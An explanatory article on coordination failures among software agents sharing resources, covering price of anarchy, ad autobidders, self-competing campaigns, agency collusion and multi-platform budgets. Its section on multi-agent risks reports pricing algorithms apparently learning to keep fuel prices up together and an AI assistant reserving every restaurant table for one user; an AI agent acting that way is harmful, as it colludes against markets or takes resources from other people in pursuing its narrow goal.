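# Coordination failures among autonomous optimisation agents that share resources

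## How agents that each do their job can produce a bad overall result

A coordination failure among software agents happens when several programs each improve the metric their operator chose, but the combined result is worse than another they could have reached. Economists have known of this pattern in road traffic since at least 1920. It now occurs wherever companies use software to make repeated decisions, including in advertising auctions, in the settings of mobile networks, and among assistants built on language models. The theory is most developed for advertising, partly because the actions (bids) and outcomes (sales) are both numbers.

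Take a firm that sells running shoes at $120 a pair and advertises in three places: beside search results, in social media feeds and on the pages of a large online shop. A separate program buys the ads in each. The search program has to bring in as many sales as it can at an average cost of no more than $30 each, and so does the social program. The retail program has to return at least $4 of sales for every dollar it spends, which on a $120 pair also comes to $30. All three pay from one pot of $3,000 a day, first come, first served. In the morning a sale costs $30 in advertising; in the evening, when fewer competitors are bidding, it costs $20. (The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.)

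If all three programs wait for the evening and divide the pot evenly, the firm gets 150 sales, 50 from each. But a program that starts in the morning while the other two wait can spend the whole pot and book 100 sales, leaving nothing for the others. So all three start in the morning, each spends $1,000, and the firm gets 100 sales. Every program has met its target, but the firm has lost a third of its possible sales, and none of the three performance reports shows the loss.

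Each of these programs is an *agent*, software that repeatedly chooses actions in pursuit of a goal someone set for it, without anyone approving each step. The firm is the *owner*, the person or company an agent acts for. An agent's *local metric* is the number its owner tells it to improve, here its own sales within the cost limit. The *overall objective* is what the owner wants from all the agents together, here total sales. The pot is a *shared resource*, which is anything several agents draw on or change. Other examples are an auction slot, a network setting or a fish stock. When the search agent spends a dollar at nine in the morning, the other two agents can't use it. That loss is an *externality*, an effect on others that the agent's own metric leaves out. The morning rush is an *equilibrium* because no agent can improve its own metric by changing only its own action. An agent that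 held back alone would get nothing.

None of the agents has a bug. A cleverer one would only start earlier.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard example in 1920. A thousand drivers want to get from A to B. A wide road takes 1 minute regardless of traffic. A narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide road and takes as long only when all 1,000 drivers use it. Every driver therefore takes the narrow road, for a total of 1,000 driver-minutes.

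Now suppose that somebody could assign the drivers. With x of them on the narrow road, the total time in driver-minutes is

x · (x/1000) + (1000 − x) · 1

The sum is smallest when its slope, x/500 − 1, is zero, so x = 500. Then 500 drivers take half a minute each and 500 take a full minute, for a total of 250 + 500 = 750 minutes. Compared with the crowded outcome, half the drivers save thirty seconds and the rest lose nothing. This split still doesn't last, because any driver on the wide road can almost halve the trip by switching.

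The waste comes from what each driver leaves out of the comparison. One more car on the narrow road adds a thousandth of a minute to the trip of every car already there. With x cars on the road, the newcomer costs the others x/1000 minutes in all, which is as much as the newcomer's own trip takes. At x = 500 the half minute of driving and the half minute of delay to others add up to the 1 minute of the wide road, and that is why the best split falls there. Beyond it every further car costs the group more than it saves, while its driver notices only half the cost. (A toll for the other half is one of the classic remedies.)

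Computer scientists measure the waste by the *price of anarchy*, which is the best achievable value of the overall objective divided by its value in the worst equilibrium. They invert the ratio when smaller values are better, so it is always at least 1. It is 1,000/750, or 4/3, on Pigou's roads and 150/100, or 1.5, for the shoe firm.

The price of anarchy depends on how sharply the shared resource degrades under load. If delays rise linearly with traffic and each driver has a negligible effect on the total, the highest price of anarchy any road network can produce is 4/3. If the narrow road's delay is (x/1000)¹⁰ instead of x/1000, the road stays quick until it is nearly full and then jams. All the drivers still take it, for the same total of 1,000 driver-minutes, but the best split puts about 787 of them on the narrow road and takes only about 285 driver-minutes. The price of anarchy is then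 about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises.

Adding capacity doesn't always help, and it can make the result worse for everyone. In Braess's paradox, 4,000 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has one stretch that always takes 45 minutes and another that takes a hundredth of a minute for each car on it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a shortcut that takes no time to drive opens between the two stretches that slow with traffic. Everyone uses it, and each trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who alone returned to an old route would need 85 minutes, so no one has a reason to switch back.

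The price of anarchy describes the worst equilibrium, so a real system can perform better than this figure suggests, and programs that keep adjusting to one another may never reach an equilibrium. Calculating it also requires choosing what to add up across the agents. Total travel time is adequate for drivers, but the right measure for competing companies is much less obvious.

### One owner or several

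The shoe firm can end its morning rush by giving each agent a separate $1,000 budget. No agent can then spend another's money, so all three wait for the evening and the firm gets its 150 sales. The firm has the authority to make this change and can check whether it worked by measuring total sales.

Suppose instead that the three agents belong to three rival shoe firms bidding for the same advertising space. Nobody can give orders to all three. It is also unclear what would count as a better result, because spending that looks like waste to the firms may be income for the seller of the space. A better result could mean more sales for the three firms together, more revenue for the seller, or cheaper shoes.

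*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, makes much the same distinction. An organisation that governs every agent can set and change each one's objectives and permissions. When several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment, none of them can do this for every agent, and their diverging incentives cause further failures. On the open internet, no authority governs the agents at all. It is easy to misjudge which of these situations applies, because a company that builds a service for human customers has an outside agent in its system as soon as one customer uses an agent instead.

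Their report covers only agents built on language models, and its account of current practice is based on conversations with a selection of companies. As of mid-2026, those companies had multiple agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The agents still interacted through documents, calendars and code that several of them could edit. Similarly, the shoe firm's agents never exchange messages but affect one another through the shared pot.

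### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

One way to sort these failures is by who owns the agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that have the same goal. Researchers demonstrated this by training one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American convention that drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of moving left. In simulated road scenes, the specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment shows that agents with the same goal can still fail when they follow different conventions. The 77.5% failure rate doesn't estimate how often this would happen on a real road, because the models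 are old and the researchers deliberately gave them conflicting conventions.

*Conflict* here means any outcome, among agents whose goals partly differ, that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for another. This is broader than the everyday meaning. It includes wars and lawsuits, but also minor cases such as one described by Hammond and colleagues, in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one user, but if every assistant does it, restaurants that were fully booked end up half empty at dinner time.

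*Collusion* is cooperation between agents that everyone else wants to compete. Petrol stations in Germany began adopting price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in places with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to keep prices up together. This is an inference from margins, and it could be true even if nobody intended the result.

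On these definitions, the shoe firm's agents are in conflict even though they work for the same company, because each counts only its own sales. Miscoordination requires identical preferences over outcomes, as with teammates who win or lose one prize together. Pigou's drivers are in conflict too, since the 500–500 split would hurt none of them. Whether agents are in conflict depends on the metric each one is given, even when they have the same owner. An owner can turn the conflict into a coordination problem by giving all its agents the same goal. This is probably worth doing, because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating, while more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse. But an agent that sees only the total has trouble telling which part of it came from its own actions.

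### How an autobidder works

Most of the worked-out theory concerns *autobidders*, agents that bid in advertising auctions on an advertiser's behalf, under a budget or a return-on-spend target. The *platform*, the company that sells the advertising space, usually runs the autobidders too.

The *second-price auction* is the simplest auction to reason about. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, or the seller's *reserve price* (the lowest price at which it will sell) if that is higher. If three advertisers bid $3, $2 and $1, the first wins and pays $2. An advertiser's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it pays if it wins, so an advertiser that knows what a slot is worth to it, and has no other constraint, can do no better than to bid that amount.

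Advertisers also have a budget, and many set a *return-on-spend target*, the least value they will accept per unit of money. Its inverse is a target cost per *conversion*, which is the result the advertiser wants after someone clicks on the ad, such as a sale or a sign-up. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, describes the usual task as getting as much total value as possible while keeping total payments within the budget and total value at or above the target times total payments. Both limits apply to the whole run of auctions, so a single purchase can return less than the target.

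This is easiest to see with four searches that the shoe firm's search agent might bid on. The agent predicts how likely a sale is if it wins the slot, and its target is an average of $30 per sale.

| Search | Chance of a sale | Highest rival bid | Cost per expected sale | Agent's bid at $50 × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trail shoes size 10 | 10% | $2.00 | $20 | $5.00, wins |
| trail running shoes | 5% | $1.40 | $28 | $2.50, wins |
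| running shoes | 4% | $1.80 | $45 | $2.00, wins |
| trainers | 2% | $1.60 | $80 | $1.00, loses |

Buying every slot except "trainers" costs $5.20 for 0.19 expected sales, or about $27 each. Adding "trainers" would push the average above $32 and break the $30 target. The agent should therefore win three auctions and lose one, which it can do by bidding $50 times the chance of a sale in every auction. The $50 is called the *bid multiplier*. It is normal for it to be well above the target, because the cheap wins let the agent pay more for another slot and still keep the average under $30.

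In general the bid is m · v, where v is the predicted value of the slot and

m = (1 + T · α_T) / (α_T + α_B)

T is the target cost per unit of value. The two alphas are *shadow prices*. α_T is how much total value would grow if the agent had one more dollar of room under the target, and α_B is how much it would grow with one more dollar of budget. A tight budget makes α_B large and lowers every bid in the same proportion. With a target and no budget limit, m equals T + 1/α_T, which is always more than T. Aggarwal and colleagues show that if the auction rewards truthful bidding and the shadow prices are right, an agent using this rule buys exactly the slots that a planner who knew all the prices would pick. The rule fails in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. Google's ad exchange has used that format since 2019.

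The "trainers" auction also contains an externality. The agent bids $1.00 there with a multiplier of $50, and would have bid $0.60 with a multiplier of $30. It loses either way, but if its bid is the second-highest, the winner pays $1.00 instead of $0.60, which raises the winner's average cost. The winner's autobidder may then have to lower its own multiplier, which changes the prices the shoe firm faces. There is a large theoretical literature on how much value rival autobidders collectively lose in this way.

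Real agents don't know prices in advance, so they estimate the multiplier from past data and correct it as they go, bidding lower when they are spending faster than the budget allows and higher when they are spending too slowly. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, good rules of this kind fall short of perfect foresight by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of auctions. This guarantee assumes that values and prices come from a fixed distribution, which can fail when many other agents are correcting their own multipliers at the same time.

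An autobidder works toward the target its owner entered, which isn't always the result the owner wants. Some Google campaigns with limited budgets had been beating their targets, and since 17 August 2026 Google has been moving such campaigns back toward the stated figure. The trade journalist Luis Rijo (2026), in *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs*, gives the example of a campaign with a 200% target and a 400% return, and treats the change as Google looking after its own income. He may be right, but the change also follows the owners' settings. An owner who liked the 400% return and never updated the target had been relying on the campaign to keep beating it.

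### What advertisers can buy in late 2026

The main automated buying products come from Google, Meta and Amazon. The table below is based on Google's *About Smart Bidding* and two guides by Rijo (2026), *Explaining Performance Max* and *Explaining Advantage+*. For Amazon, it uses *Amazon Becomes Seller, Planner and Grader* by the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026).

| Product | The advertiser sets | The system chooses |
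|---|---|---|
| Google Smart Bidding | Most conversions or most conversion value, with or without a target cost or return | The bid in every auction |
| Google Performance Max | Budget, conversion goal, ad material, hints about likely buyers, optional target cost or return | Where to advertise (Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and others), which text and images to combine, the bid |
| Meta Advantage+ | Objective, budget, country, ad material, optional cost cap, bid cap or minimum return | Who sees which version, where and at what price |
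| Amazon Full-Funnel Campaigns (US only) | Budget, products, approved ad material | The plan, the purchases, and how money moves between sponsored ads, display, video and streaming TV |

The settings change from month to month, sometimes giving advertisers more control and sometimes less. In October Google began letting advertisers rank channels as high or low priority and cap the low-priority ones at a share of the daily budget. Google applies the cap on a best-effort basis, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period*. In the same article, a Google product manager says that bids on a steady campaign scale in proportion to a new target, which is about what one would expect of a system built around a multiplier. Hutchinson (2026) reported in August, in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements*, that brands would no longer decide which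 of Meta's apps carry their ads.

Amazon now calls its whole advertising platform "Amazon Ads Agent", but the agent itself was still in a closed test at the end of October (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon calls its ad platform an agent*). An earlier tool of the same name turns an uploaded media plan into campaigns, budgets and targeting, which a person reviews before launch (AdNews, 2026, *Amazon Ads brings it's AI campaign agent to Australia*). Software that stops there for approval is closer to a drafting aid than to an agent. Amazon also sells automated campaigns under the label DVA+, with seven objectives and a limit of 20 products. Changing the performance measure on one of these campaigns restarts its learning (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon caps its automated DVA+ campaigns at 20 products*).

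None of the settings in the table refers to what the advertiser spends with the other two companies. Even within Google, the agents can be separate. A Smart Bidding strategy can cover several campaigns, but Performance Max doesn't allow this, so a firm with one Performance Max campaign for trail shoes and another for road shoes has two bidders with two targets. Rijo notes that Google suggests running fewer campaigns with more in each.

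## Campaigns of one advertiser that bid against each other

Suppose the shoe firm runs one campaign for trail shoes and another for road shoes, each with its own autobidder, and someone searches for "running shoes". The ad slot is worth $8 to the trail campaign and $6 to the road campaign, the prices at which each would exactly meet its return-on-spend target. The highest bid from any other advertiser is $3. If both campaigns enter a second-price auction and bid what the slot is worth to them, the trail campaign wins and pays $6, the road campaign's bid. If only the trail campaign enters, it wins the same slot for $3, so entering both campaigns doubles the price the firm pays.

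Neither campaign's report would reveal this. The trail campaign bought $8 of value for $6, and the road campaign spent nothing.

Autobidders make the problem worse because they usually bid above value. If both campaigns bid double their value, the bids are $16 and $12, and the firm pays $12 for a slot worth $8. If only the trail campaign had bid, it would still have paid $3. If the multipliers differ, the campaign that values the slot less may win. With a multiplier of 1.25 for trail shoes and 2 for road shoes, the road campaign wins by $12 to $10, and the firm pays $10 for a slot worth $6.

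### Letting only the strongest campaign bid

*On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses one of the simplest remedies. In its model, N autobidders take part in T successive second-price auctions. In each auction, every autobidder draws its value at random from the same distribution, and the highest outside bid comes from a second distribution. The outside bid can also represent a reserve price. Each autobidder tries to maximise its total value while keeping its total payments no higher than that value. Its *utility* is value minus payment, so an autobidder with negative total utility has missed this target.

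The paper compares independent and coordinated bidding. Under independent bidding, every autobidder submits its algorithm's bid. Under coordinated bidding, a planner lets only the autobidder with the highest value submit its algorithm's bid and enters zero for the others.

Coordination saves money whenever the firm's second-best campaign would have set the price. But the algorithms learn from their own past, and coordination gives them a different past, so they may end up overbidding more than they would have done separately. A trail campaign that bids $16 also beats an outside bid of $10, and then pays $10 for a slot worth $8. Guan and colleagues weigh the saving against the worst case of this loss:

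Δ = E[(v₂ − d)₊ − (d − v₁)₊]

v₁ and v₂ are the highest and second-highest values among the firm's campaigns, d is the outside bid, and E is the average over all auctions. The small plus sign means a negative difference counts as zero. With values of 8 and 6 and an outside bid of 3, the saving is 3 and the loss is 0. With an outside bid of 10, the saving is 0 and the loss is 2.

If Δ is zero or more, coordination raises each autobidder's expected utility by at least TΔ/N for any bidding algorithm that never bids below value. The proof has two steps. First, independent autobidders that overbid can't have more utility than they would if they all bid their values, because the extra wins cost more than they are worth and the inflated bids raise the others' prices. Second, coordinated autobidders together gain at least Δ more per auction on average than they would if they all bid their values.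 They share this gain equally because each has the highest value one time in N.

Take four campaigns whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, with an outside bid that is uniform too. For a given v₂, the average saving over all outside bids is v₂²/2. The second-highest of four uniform draws has an average square of 2/5, so the first term of Δ is 1/5. For a given v₁, the average loss is (1 − v₁)²/2, and the average of (1 − v₁)² is 1/15, so the second term is 1/30. That leaves

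Δ = 1/5 − 1/30 = 1/6

Over 4,000 auctions, each campaign therefore gains at least 4,000/24, or about 167, in units where the best possible slot is worth 1.

The condition gets easier to meet as the firm adds campaigns, because the highest two of many draws are both likely to be high. Under the same assumptions, Δ is 0 for two campaigns and 1/10 for three. If the two campaigns face two outside bidders instead of one, Δ falls to −1/10.

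### What happens when Δ is negative

To show that the guarantee fails below zero, Guan and colleagues construct an awkward algorithm in their appendix. It bids the campaign's value until the first time the campaign has to bid zero, and from then on it bids the maximum of 1. Under independent bidding no campaign ever bids zero, so they all go on bidding their values. Under coordination each campaign has to bid zero as soon as another one is stronger, and after that it bids 1 whenever its turn comes. The firm then wins nearly every auction, including those where the outside bid is higher than anything the slot is worth to it. Each campaign's expected utility changes by

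(T/N) · Δ + L · (1 − N⁻ᵀ)/(N − 1)

where L is the average of the loss term (d − v₁)₊. The second part comes from the early auctions, before the campaigns start bidding 1, and can never exceed L/(N − 1). The first part keeps growing with every auction, so a negative Δ eventually wins out. With two campaigns against two outside bidders, L is 2/15, and coordination leaves both campaigns worse off in any run of more than two auctions.

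No sensible company would deploy such an algorithm, but it matters because it shows where the guarantee fails, and the guarantee is supposed to hold for every algorithm that overbids.

In a more realistic family of algorithms, *mirror descent*, the autobidder adjusts its bids based on the results of earlier auctions. It bids (1 + 1/λ) times the value of a slot, starting at λ = 1, so its first bid is twice the value. When it buys a slot for less than its value, it lowers λ and bids higher next time, and when it overpays, it raises λ and bids lower. In the version that Guan and colleagues simulate, the autobidder updates λ by multiplying it by exp(−g/√T), where g is the utility from the latest auction.

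With these algorithms, coordination never lowers the firm's total value in the long run, even if Δ is negative. The money it saves lets the autobidders win more slots while still meeting the return target. Independent bidding can't do better, as a comparison with a hypothetical single bidder shows. This bidder always has the firm's highest value and highest bid, and competes only with outsiders. It wins whenever any of the separate campaigns would have won, gets at least as much value and pays no more. Over a long run it also meets the return target, apart from an error per auction that shrinks toward zero. The coordinated campaigns settle at the most value that any such bidder can collect within the target.

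When Δ is positive, the coordinated multipliers keep rising without limit, and the firm eventually wins almost every auction. No other way of coordinating the bids gets more value in the long run. The strategy is somewhat risky because it assumes that outside bids don't respond. A rival autobidder that raised its own bids could make the firm pay far too much before the multipliers came down again. Guan and colleagues leave the case of adaptive outside bidders to future work.

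### How large the simulated gains are

They also ran each of eight settings 100 times, with 4,000 to 20,000 auctions per run. The figures below are averages per auction, summed across the firm's campaigns.

| How campaigns get their values | Campaigns | Utility, independent | Utility, coordinated | Value, independent | Value, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same uniform distribution | 2 | −0.011 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.666 |
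| Same uniform distribution | 3 | −0.049 | 0.153 | 0.712 | 0.748 |
| Same uniform distribution | 4 | −0.077 | 0.302 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| Different distributions | 2 | 0.049 | 0.219 | 0.715 | 0.718 |
| Different distributions | 3 | −0.014 | 0.258 | 0.619 | 0.633 |
| Different distributions | 5 | −0.062 | 0.619 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Drawn from real ad prices | 4 | −0.040 | 0.155 | 0.620 | 0.928 |
| Drawn from real ad prices | 5 | −0.065 | 0.172 | 0.608 | 0.958 |

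The third row is the case worked out above. The independent campaigns paid 0.851 per auction for 0.774 of value and missed their targets. The coordinated campaigns paid 0.498 for 0.800. Spending fell by 41%, while value rose by only 3%. The coordinated figures are almost exactly what the firm would get by winning every auction, since the best of four uniform values averages 0.8 and the outside bid averages 0.5. Utility rose by 0.379, more than twice the guaranteed 1/6.

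The last two rows show much larger gains in value, of half or more, but a real advertiser shouldn't expect a 50% gain on this evidence because the campaigns were imaginary. The prices come from a public dataset of about 2.5 million auctions from the ad-buying company iPinYou. The dataset records only winning prices, without the bidders' identities, so the researchers drew the campaigns' values from the pool of prices. They drew the outside bids from the same pool and multiplied each by a random factor between 1 and 2.

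Identical distributions are also a strong assumption. When Guan and colleagues drop it, the firm's total utility still rises by at least TΔ, but an individual campaign can lose. Their proof that total value rises also requires each campaign's value to exceed the outside bid on average in the auctions where that campaign is the firm's strongest. In the three simulations with different distributions, total value rose by less than 3%. An owner can accept a loss in one campaign if the total rises, but a manager whose bonus depends only on road shoes may not.

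All of this concerns second-price auctions. In a first-price auction, a weaker campaign can raise the price only if it leads the stronger one to bid higher.

### How Google and Meta handle overlapping ads

A firm that buys search ads from Google doesn't have to build its own system to stop them from bidding against each other. When several of the firm's keywords lead to the same web domain, Google enters only one of them in a search auction, and what the firm pays then depends on other advertisers. Google's *About keyword matching options* says there will be "only one bid in the ad auction" even when several similar keywords fit a search.

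Google chooses that one bid differently from the model. It gives first priority to an exact-match keyword that is identical to the search, then to looser keywords or Performance Max search themes that are identical to it. If nothing is identical, software picks the most relevant group of ads, and any remaining choice is made by Ad Rank, a score that combines the bid with the quality and context of the ad. So if the road campaign has the exact-match keyword "running shoes" and the trail campaign has only a looser match, the road campaign enters. The firm still pays $3, but for a slot worth $6 instead of $8. Google's rule removes the inflated price but does not always enter the campaign that would get the most value from the slot.

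The order of priority doesn't apply to Shopping campaigns, so a product ad can appear beside the same firm's text ad, and Google doesn't say whether the two affect each other's price. A campaign short of budget may miss auctions it had priority for. Google holds a separate auction for each location on the page. Google's *Improving Search ads relevance lower down the page* (2025) explains that an advertiser that appears among the top ads can now enter the auction for the bottom ads too, though it never bids against itself in either. In Google's internal tests, bottom ads produced about 14% more conversions after the change.

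Meta has had a similar rule. According to a Facebook help text reproduced in Brandee's *About Delivery Insights* (2019), Facebook uses past campaign data to pick an advertiser's most competitive ad set (a group of ads that share a budget and an audience) and removes the advertiser's other ad sets from the auction. Jon Loomer's practitioner's guide, *how auction overlap impacts delivery of facebook ads*, describes the idea that overlapping ad sets drive up their own price as a long-held myth.

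An ad set that Facebook keeps removing from auctions gets few chances to appear and may perform badly for that reason alone. Facebook reported the share of auctions each ad set missed this way and advised merging ad sets that often collided. In its example, an ad set aimed at fans of the firm's page misses half its auctions, and 60% of those misses are caused by another ad set aimed at visitors to the firm's website. Under Facebook's advice, the owner would move both budgets and both audiences into the second ad set. This is a blunt form of coordination, since it replaces two agents with one, but it is probably enough for a firm with similar products.

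On Yandex, by contrast, ads from different groups may compete with each other in the auction, and the most effective one wins, according to the company's *Selecting ads by exact keyword match*.

In the opening example, Google or Meta would give up $3 of revenue by keeping the road campaign out. They may do so partly because the owner could get the same result by merging its campaigns.

### An agency that bids for rivals

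Suppose the $8 and $6 bids belong to two rival shoe firms that have hired the same marketing agency. Google's rule doesn't help the agency, because the ads lead to different domains. But the agency can hold back the weaker client's bid, and the seller again gets $3 instead of $6. This time, though, the seller could reasonably expect the two firms to compete, and an agreement between rivals to hold back bids is collusion.

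Guan and colleagues use one model for coordination within a firm and between rivals. They count only the welfare of the bidders who coordinate, and suggest that the group could redistribute the gains where some members lose. Within one firm this is an internal accounting transfer, but between rivals it would mean paying a competitor to stay out of an auction.

An agency can depress prices without such payments. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) models an agency that maximises its clients' joint profit but loses any client that would do better alone. This gives the agency less freedom than an advertiser bidding for its own campaigns. In one of the paper's examples, moving a client to a lower slot would raise joint profit from 650 to 655 but cut that client's own profit from 150 to 145, so the client would leave.

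Their main example has five advertisers who value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four slots that bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. In the *generalised second-price auction*, which Google and Microsoft used for search ads at the time, the highest bidder gets the best slot, the second-highest bidder gets the next slot, and so on, and each winner pays the next-highest bid per click. Without an agency, the seller earns 96 in the standard equilibrium.

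If one agency represents the first and third advertisers, it lowers the third one's bid from 2.3 to 1.6, which is just enough to keep its slot. The second advertiser, who isn't a client, now pays less for its own slot, so it has less reason to want the top one and cuts its bid from 3.15 to 2.8. This lowers the price of the top slot for the agency's other client. Revenue falls to 82, and half of the loss comes from the second advertiser's lower bid. If the agency wants its bids to look like ordinary competition, it can still reduce revenue to 86.

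The agency does less damage under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* mechanism, which Facebook used. The mechanism charges each winner for the value its presence takes away from the bidders below it. An advertiser outside the agency can do no better than bid its true value, so it doesn't lower its bid in response to the agency. Revenue in the same example is 86. The slots also go to the advertisers who value them most, whereas an agency in a generalised second-price auction can sometimes gain by changing that order.

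These results are theoretical and assume that all bidders know one another's values. Decarolis and colleagues describe seven agency networks in the United States that bid through central trading desks, so one desk increasingly often represents several advertisers in the same auction. In the example, an agency representing four of the five advertisers would cut revenue to 60. Dividing its clients between two competing agencies can restore part of the lost revenue, but if the agencies' clients are close neighbours in the ranking, there may be no stable set of bids.

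Whether this is illegal depends on the country. Some countries ban price coordination whatever its effects. Others punish only explicit agreements, and the clients never have to speak to each other because the agency runs an algorithm that aims to maximise their joint profit. Decarolis and colleagues suggest that sellers could limit the damage with reserve prices, without changing the auction format.

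Separate pricing algorithms may also learn to keep prices up without a shared agency, as Hammond and colleagues infer from the rise in margins at German petrol stations. That would be harder to prove, since there may be no joint goal in anyone's code. When an agency is involved, somebody chose to maximise the clients' combined profit, and an investigator can ask to see where the code does this.

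## Dividing one budget among several platforms

Separate budgets of $1,000 stopped the shoe firm's three agents from racing each other for money, but equal shares aren't necessarily the best ones. The firm has to decide how to divide the money itself, and it can't pick individual auctions on any of the three platforms. It can only set a budget, a return-on-spend target or both on each platform, and then read the results.

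Deng, Golrezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-channel Autobidding with Budget and ROI Constraints*, work out how well an advertiser can do with only those settings. They compare them with an ideal plan that chooses every purchase on every platform so as to

maximise V₁ + V₂ + … + V_M

while keeping V₁ + … + V_M ≥ γ · (D₁ + … + D_M)

and D₁ + … + D_M ≤ B

V_j is the number of conversions from platform j, and D_j is the money spent there. B is the total budget, and γ is the number of conversions the advertiser requires per unit of money, so a target cost of $30 per sale means γ = 1/30. Both limits apply to totals across all platforms, so one platform can return less than γ if another makes up for it.

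Each platform's autobidder solves the same kind of problem for its own platform, using the budget and target entered there, and does not account for the other platforms.

### Why separate targets can fail

Deng and colleagues give an example with two platforms and three possible purchases. One version of it looks like this:

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2, small purchase | Platform 2, large purchase |
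|---|---|---|---|
| Conversions | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| Cost | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The advertiser wants at least one conversion per unit of money overall and has no budget limit. The best plan is to take the free conversion and the small purchase, for 10 conversions at a cost of 10. The small purchase falls just short of the target on its own, but the free conversion makes up the difference. Adding the large purchase would bring the total to 28 conversions at a cost of 30, which misses the target.

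Now suppose the advertiser can enter only a target on each platform. Both purchases on platform 2 return 0.9 conversions per unit of money. The autobidder makes both if the target is 0.9 or less and neither if it is higher, so no target gets it to make only the small one. The advertiser has to set a target that keeps the autobidder out of platform 2, and gets 1 conversion instead of 10. If the small purchase brings X conversions instead of 9, and the two purchases cost 1 + X and twice that, the best plan gets 1 + X conversions while separate targets still get 1. The loss therefore has no upper limit as X grows.

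A budget of 10 on platform 2, with no target, solves the problem. The autobidder then gets 9 conversions there, whether it makes the small purchase or wins the large one half the time.

Real platforms sell many slots with different returns, so such an abrupt jump is probably rare. In *Platform Competition in the Autobidding World*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) assume that the value an advertiser wins on each platform rises smoothly with its bid, and that each further increase adds less than the one before. An advertiser with a return target and no budget limit can then reach the best plan by choosing a suitable target for each platform. They attribute the difference from Deng and colleagues' result to the budget limit in Deng and colleagues' model. That explanation can't apply to the example here, which has no budget limit. The problem here comes from the jump on platform 2, which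 the smoothness assumption rules out.

### Why budgets are enough

Deng and colleagues prove that an advertiser who sets the right budget on each platform, and no targets, gets as many conversions as the ideal plan. In their proof, each budget equals the amount the ideal plan spends on that platform. Each autobidder could copy its own part of the plan, so it gets at least as many conversions for no more money. The totals therefore stay within the overall budget and meet the overall target. Total conversions can't exceed the ideal plan's, because that plan is the best one within those limits. The same argument works when an auction sells several slots at once.

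This argument has a gap if some days are better than others. It sets each budget at the ideal plan's average daily spending, but the autobidder in the model must stay within that budget every day. Suppose that on half of all days a platform sells up to 20 conversions at $10 each, and on the other half every conversion costs $40. With an average of $100 a day to spend, the ideal plan spends $200 on each cheap day and nothing on expensive days, and gets an average of 10 conversions a day. A fixed daily budget of $100 gets 10 conversions on cheap days and 2.5 on expensive days, an average of 6.25. The theorem holds when days are alike or when the autobidder can shift money between them.

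According to Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies*, a campaign can have a total budget for a range of dates, which the system tries to use as fully as possible over that period. Duan, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptable Budget Planner for Enhancing Budget-Constrained Auto-Bidding in Online Advertising*, put a separate planner above the autobidder. The planner divides the budget among the stages of a campaign, the autobidder spends each stage's share, and the planner revises the division using results from earlier rounds. The planner divides the budget over time, so an advertiser would still need some way to divide it among platforms.

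### Equal marginal returns

The theorem says that the right budgets exist without saying what they are. To find them, the shoe firm has to know what additional money would bring on each platform. Suppose each further $500 a day adds this many sales:

| Step of $500 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 40 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Social | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

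With $2,000 split evenly, search brings 50 sales at a cost of $20 each and social brings 38 at about $26 each, for a total of 88. Moving $500 from search to social would raise the total to 94, the most the firm can get for $2,000. If a manager instead moves $500 from social to search because search has the lower average cost per sale, search gains 5 sales, social loses 18, and the total falls to 75.

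The manager went wrong by comparing averages. Search has a low average cost because its first $500 brings in so many sales, but the firm already spends that money there. Under the rule of *equal marginal returns*, the firm should keep moving money until the last dollar spent on each platform brings in the same number of sales. With steps as large as $500, the match can only be approximate.

At the best split, another $500 would buy 14 more sales, all on social. Each extra dollar of budget therefore yields about 0.028 sales, which is the budget's shadow price, and each extra sale costs about $36. If an extra sale is worth more than that to the firm, the firm should raise the budget.

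The rule also holds when the firm has a target instead of a budget. Suppose it will spend any amount as long as the average sale costs no more than $30. The best plan in whole steps puts $1,000 into search and $3,000 into social, and gets 140 sales at an average cost of about $28.60. The last step on each platform costs $50 a sale, even though search averages $20 and social averages about $33.

If the firm enters its $30 target on both platforms, search stops spending at $1,500 and social at $2,000, and the firm gets only 123 sales. To reach 140 sales with targets alone, it would have to enter $20 for search and $33.33 for social. Using the same target on both platforms makes their average costs similar, but the firm needs the cost of the last sale on each to be similar.

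When both limits matter, the last conversion on every platform should cost

(1 + λ) / (λγ + μ)

Here λ is the shadow price of the return target and μ is the shadow price of the budget. This is the autobidder's bid-multiplier formula in different notation. On a platform with second-price auctions, the multiplier is also the marginal cost, because the extra slots won by raising it slightly cost about as much as the new bid. The firm should therefore use the same multiplier on all such platforms.

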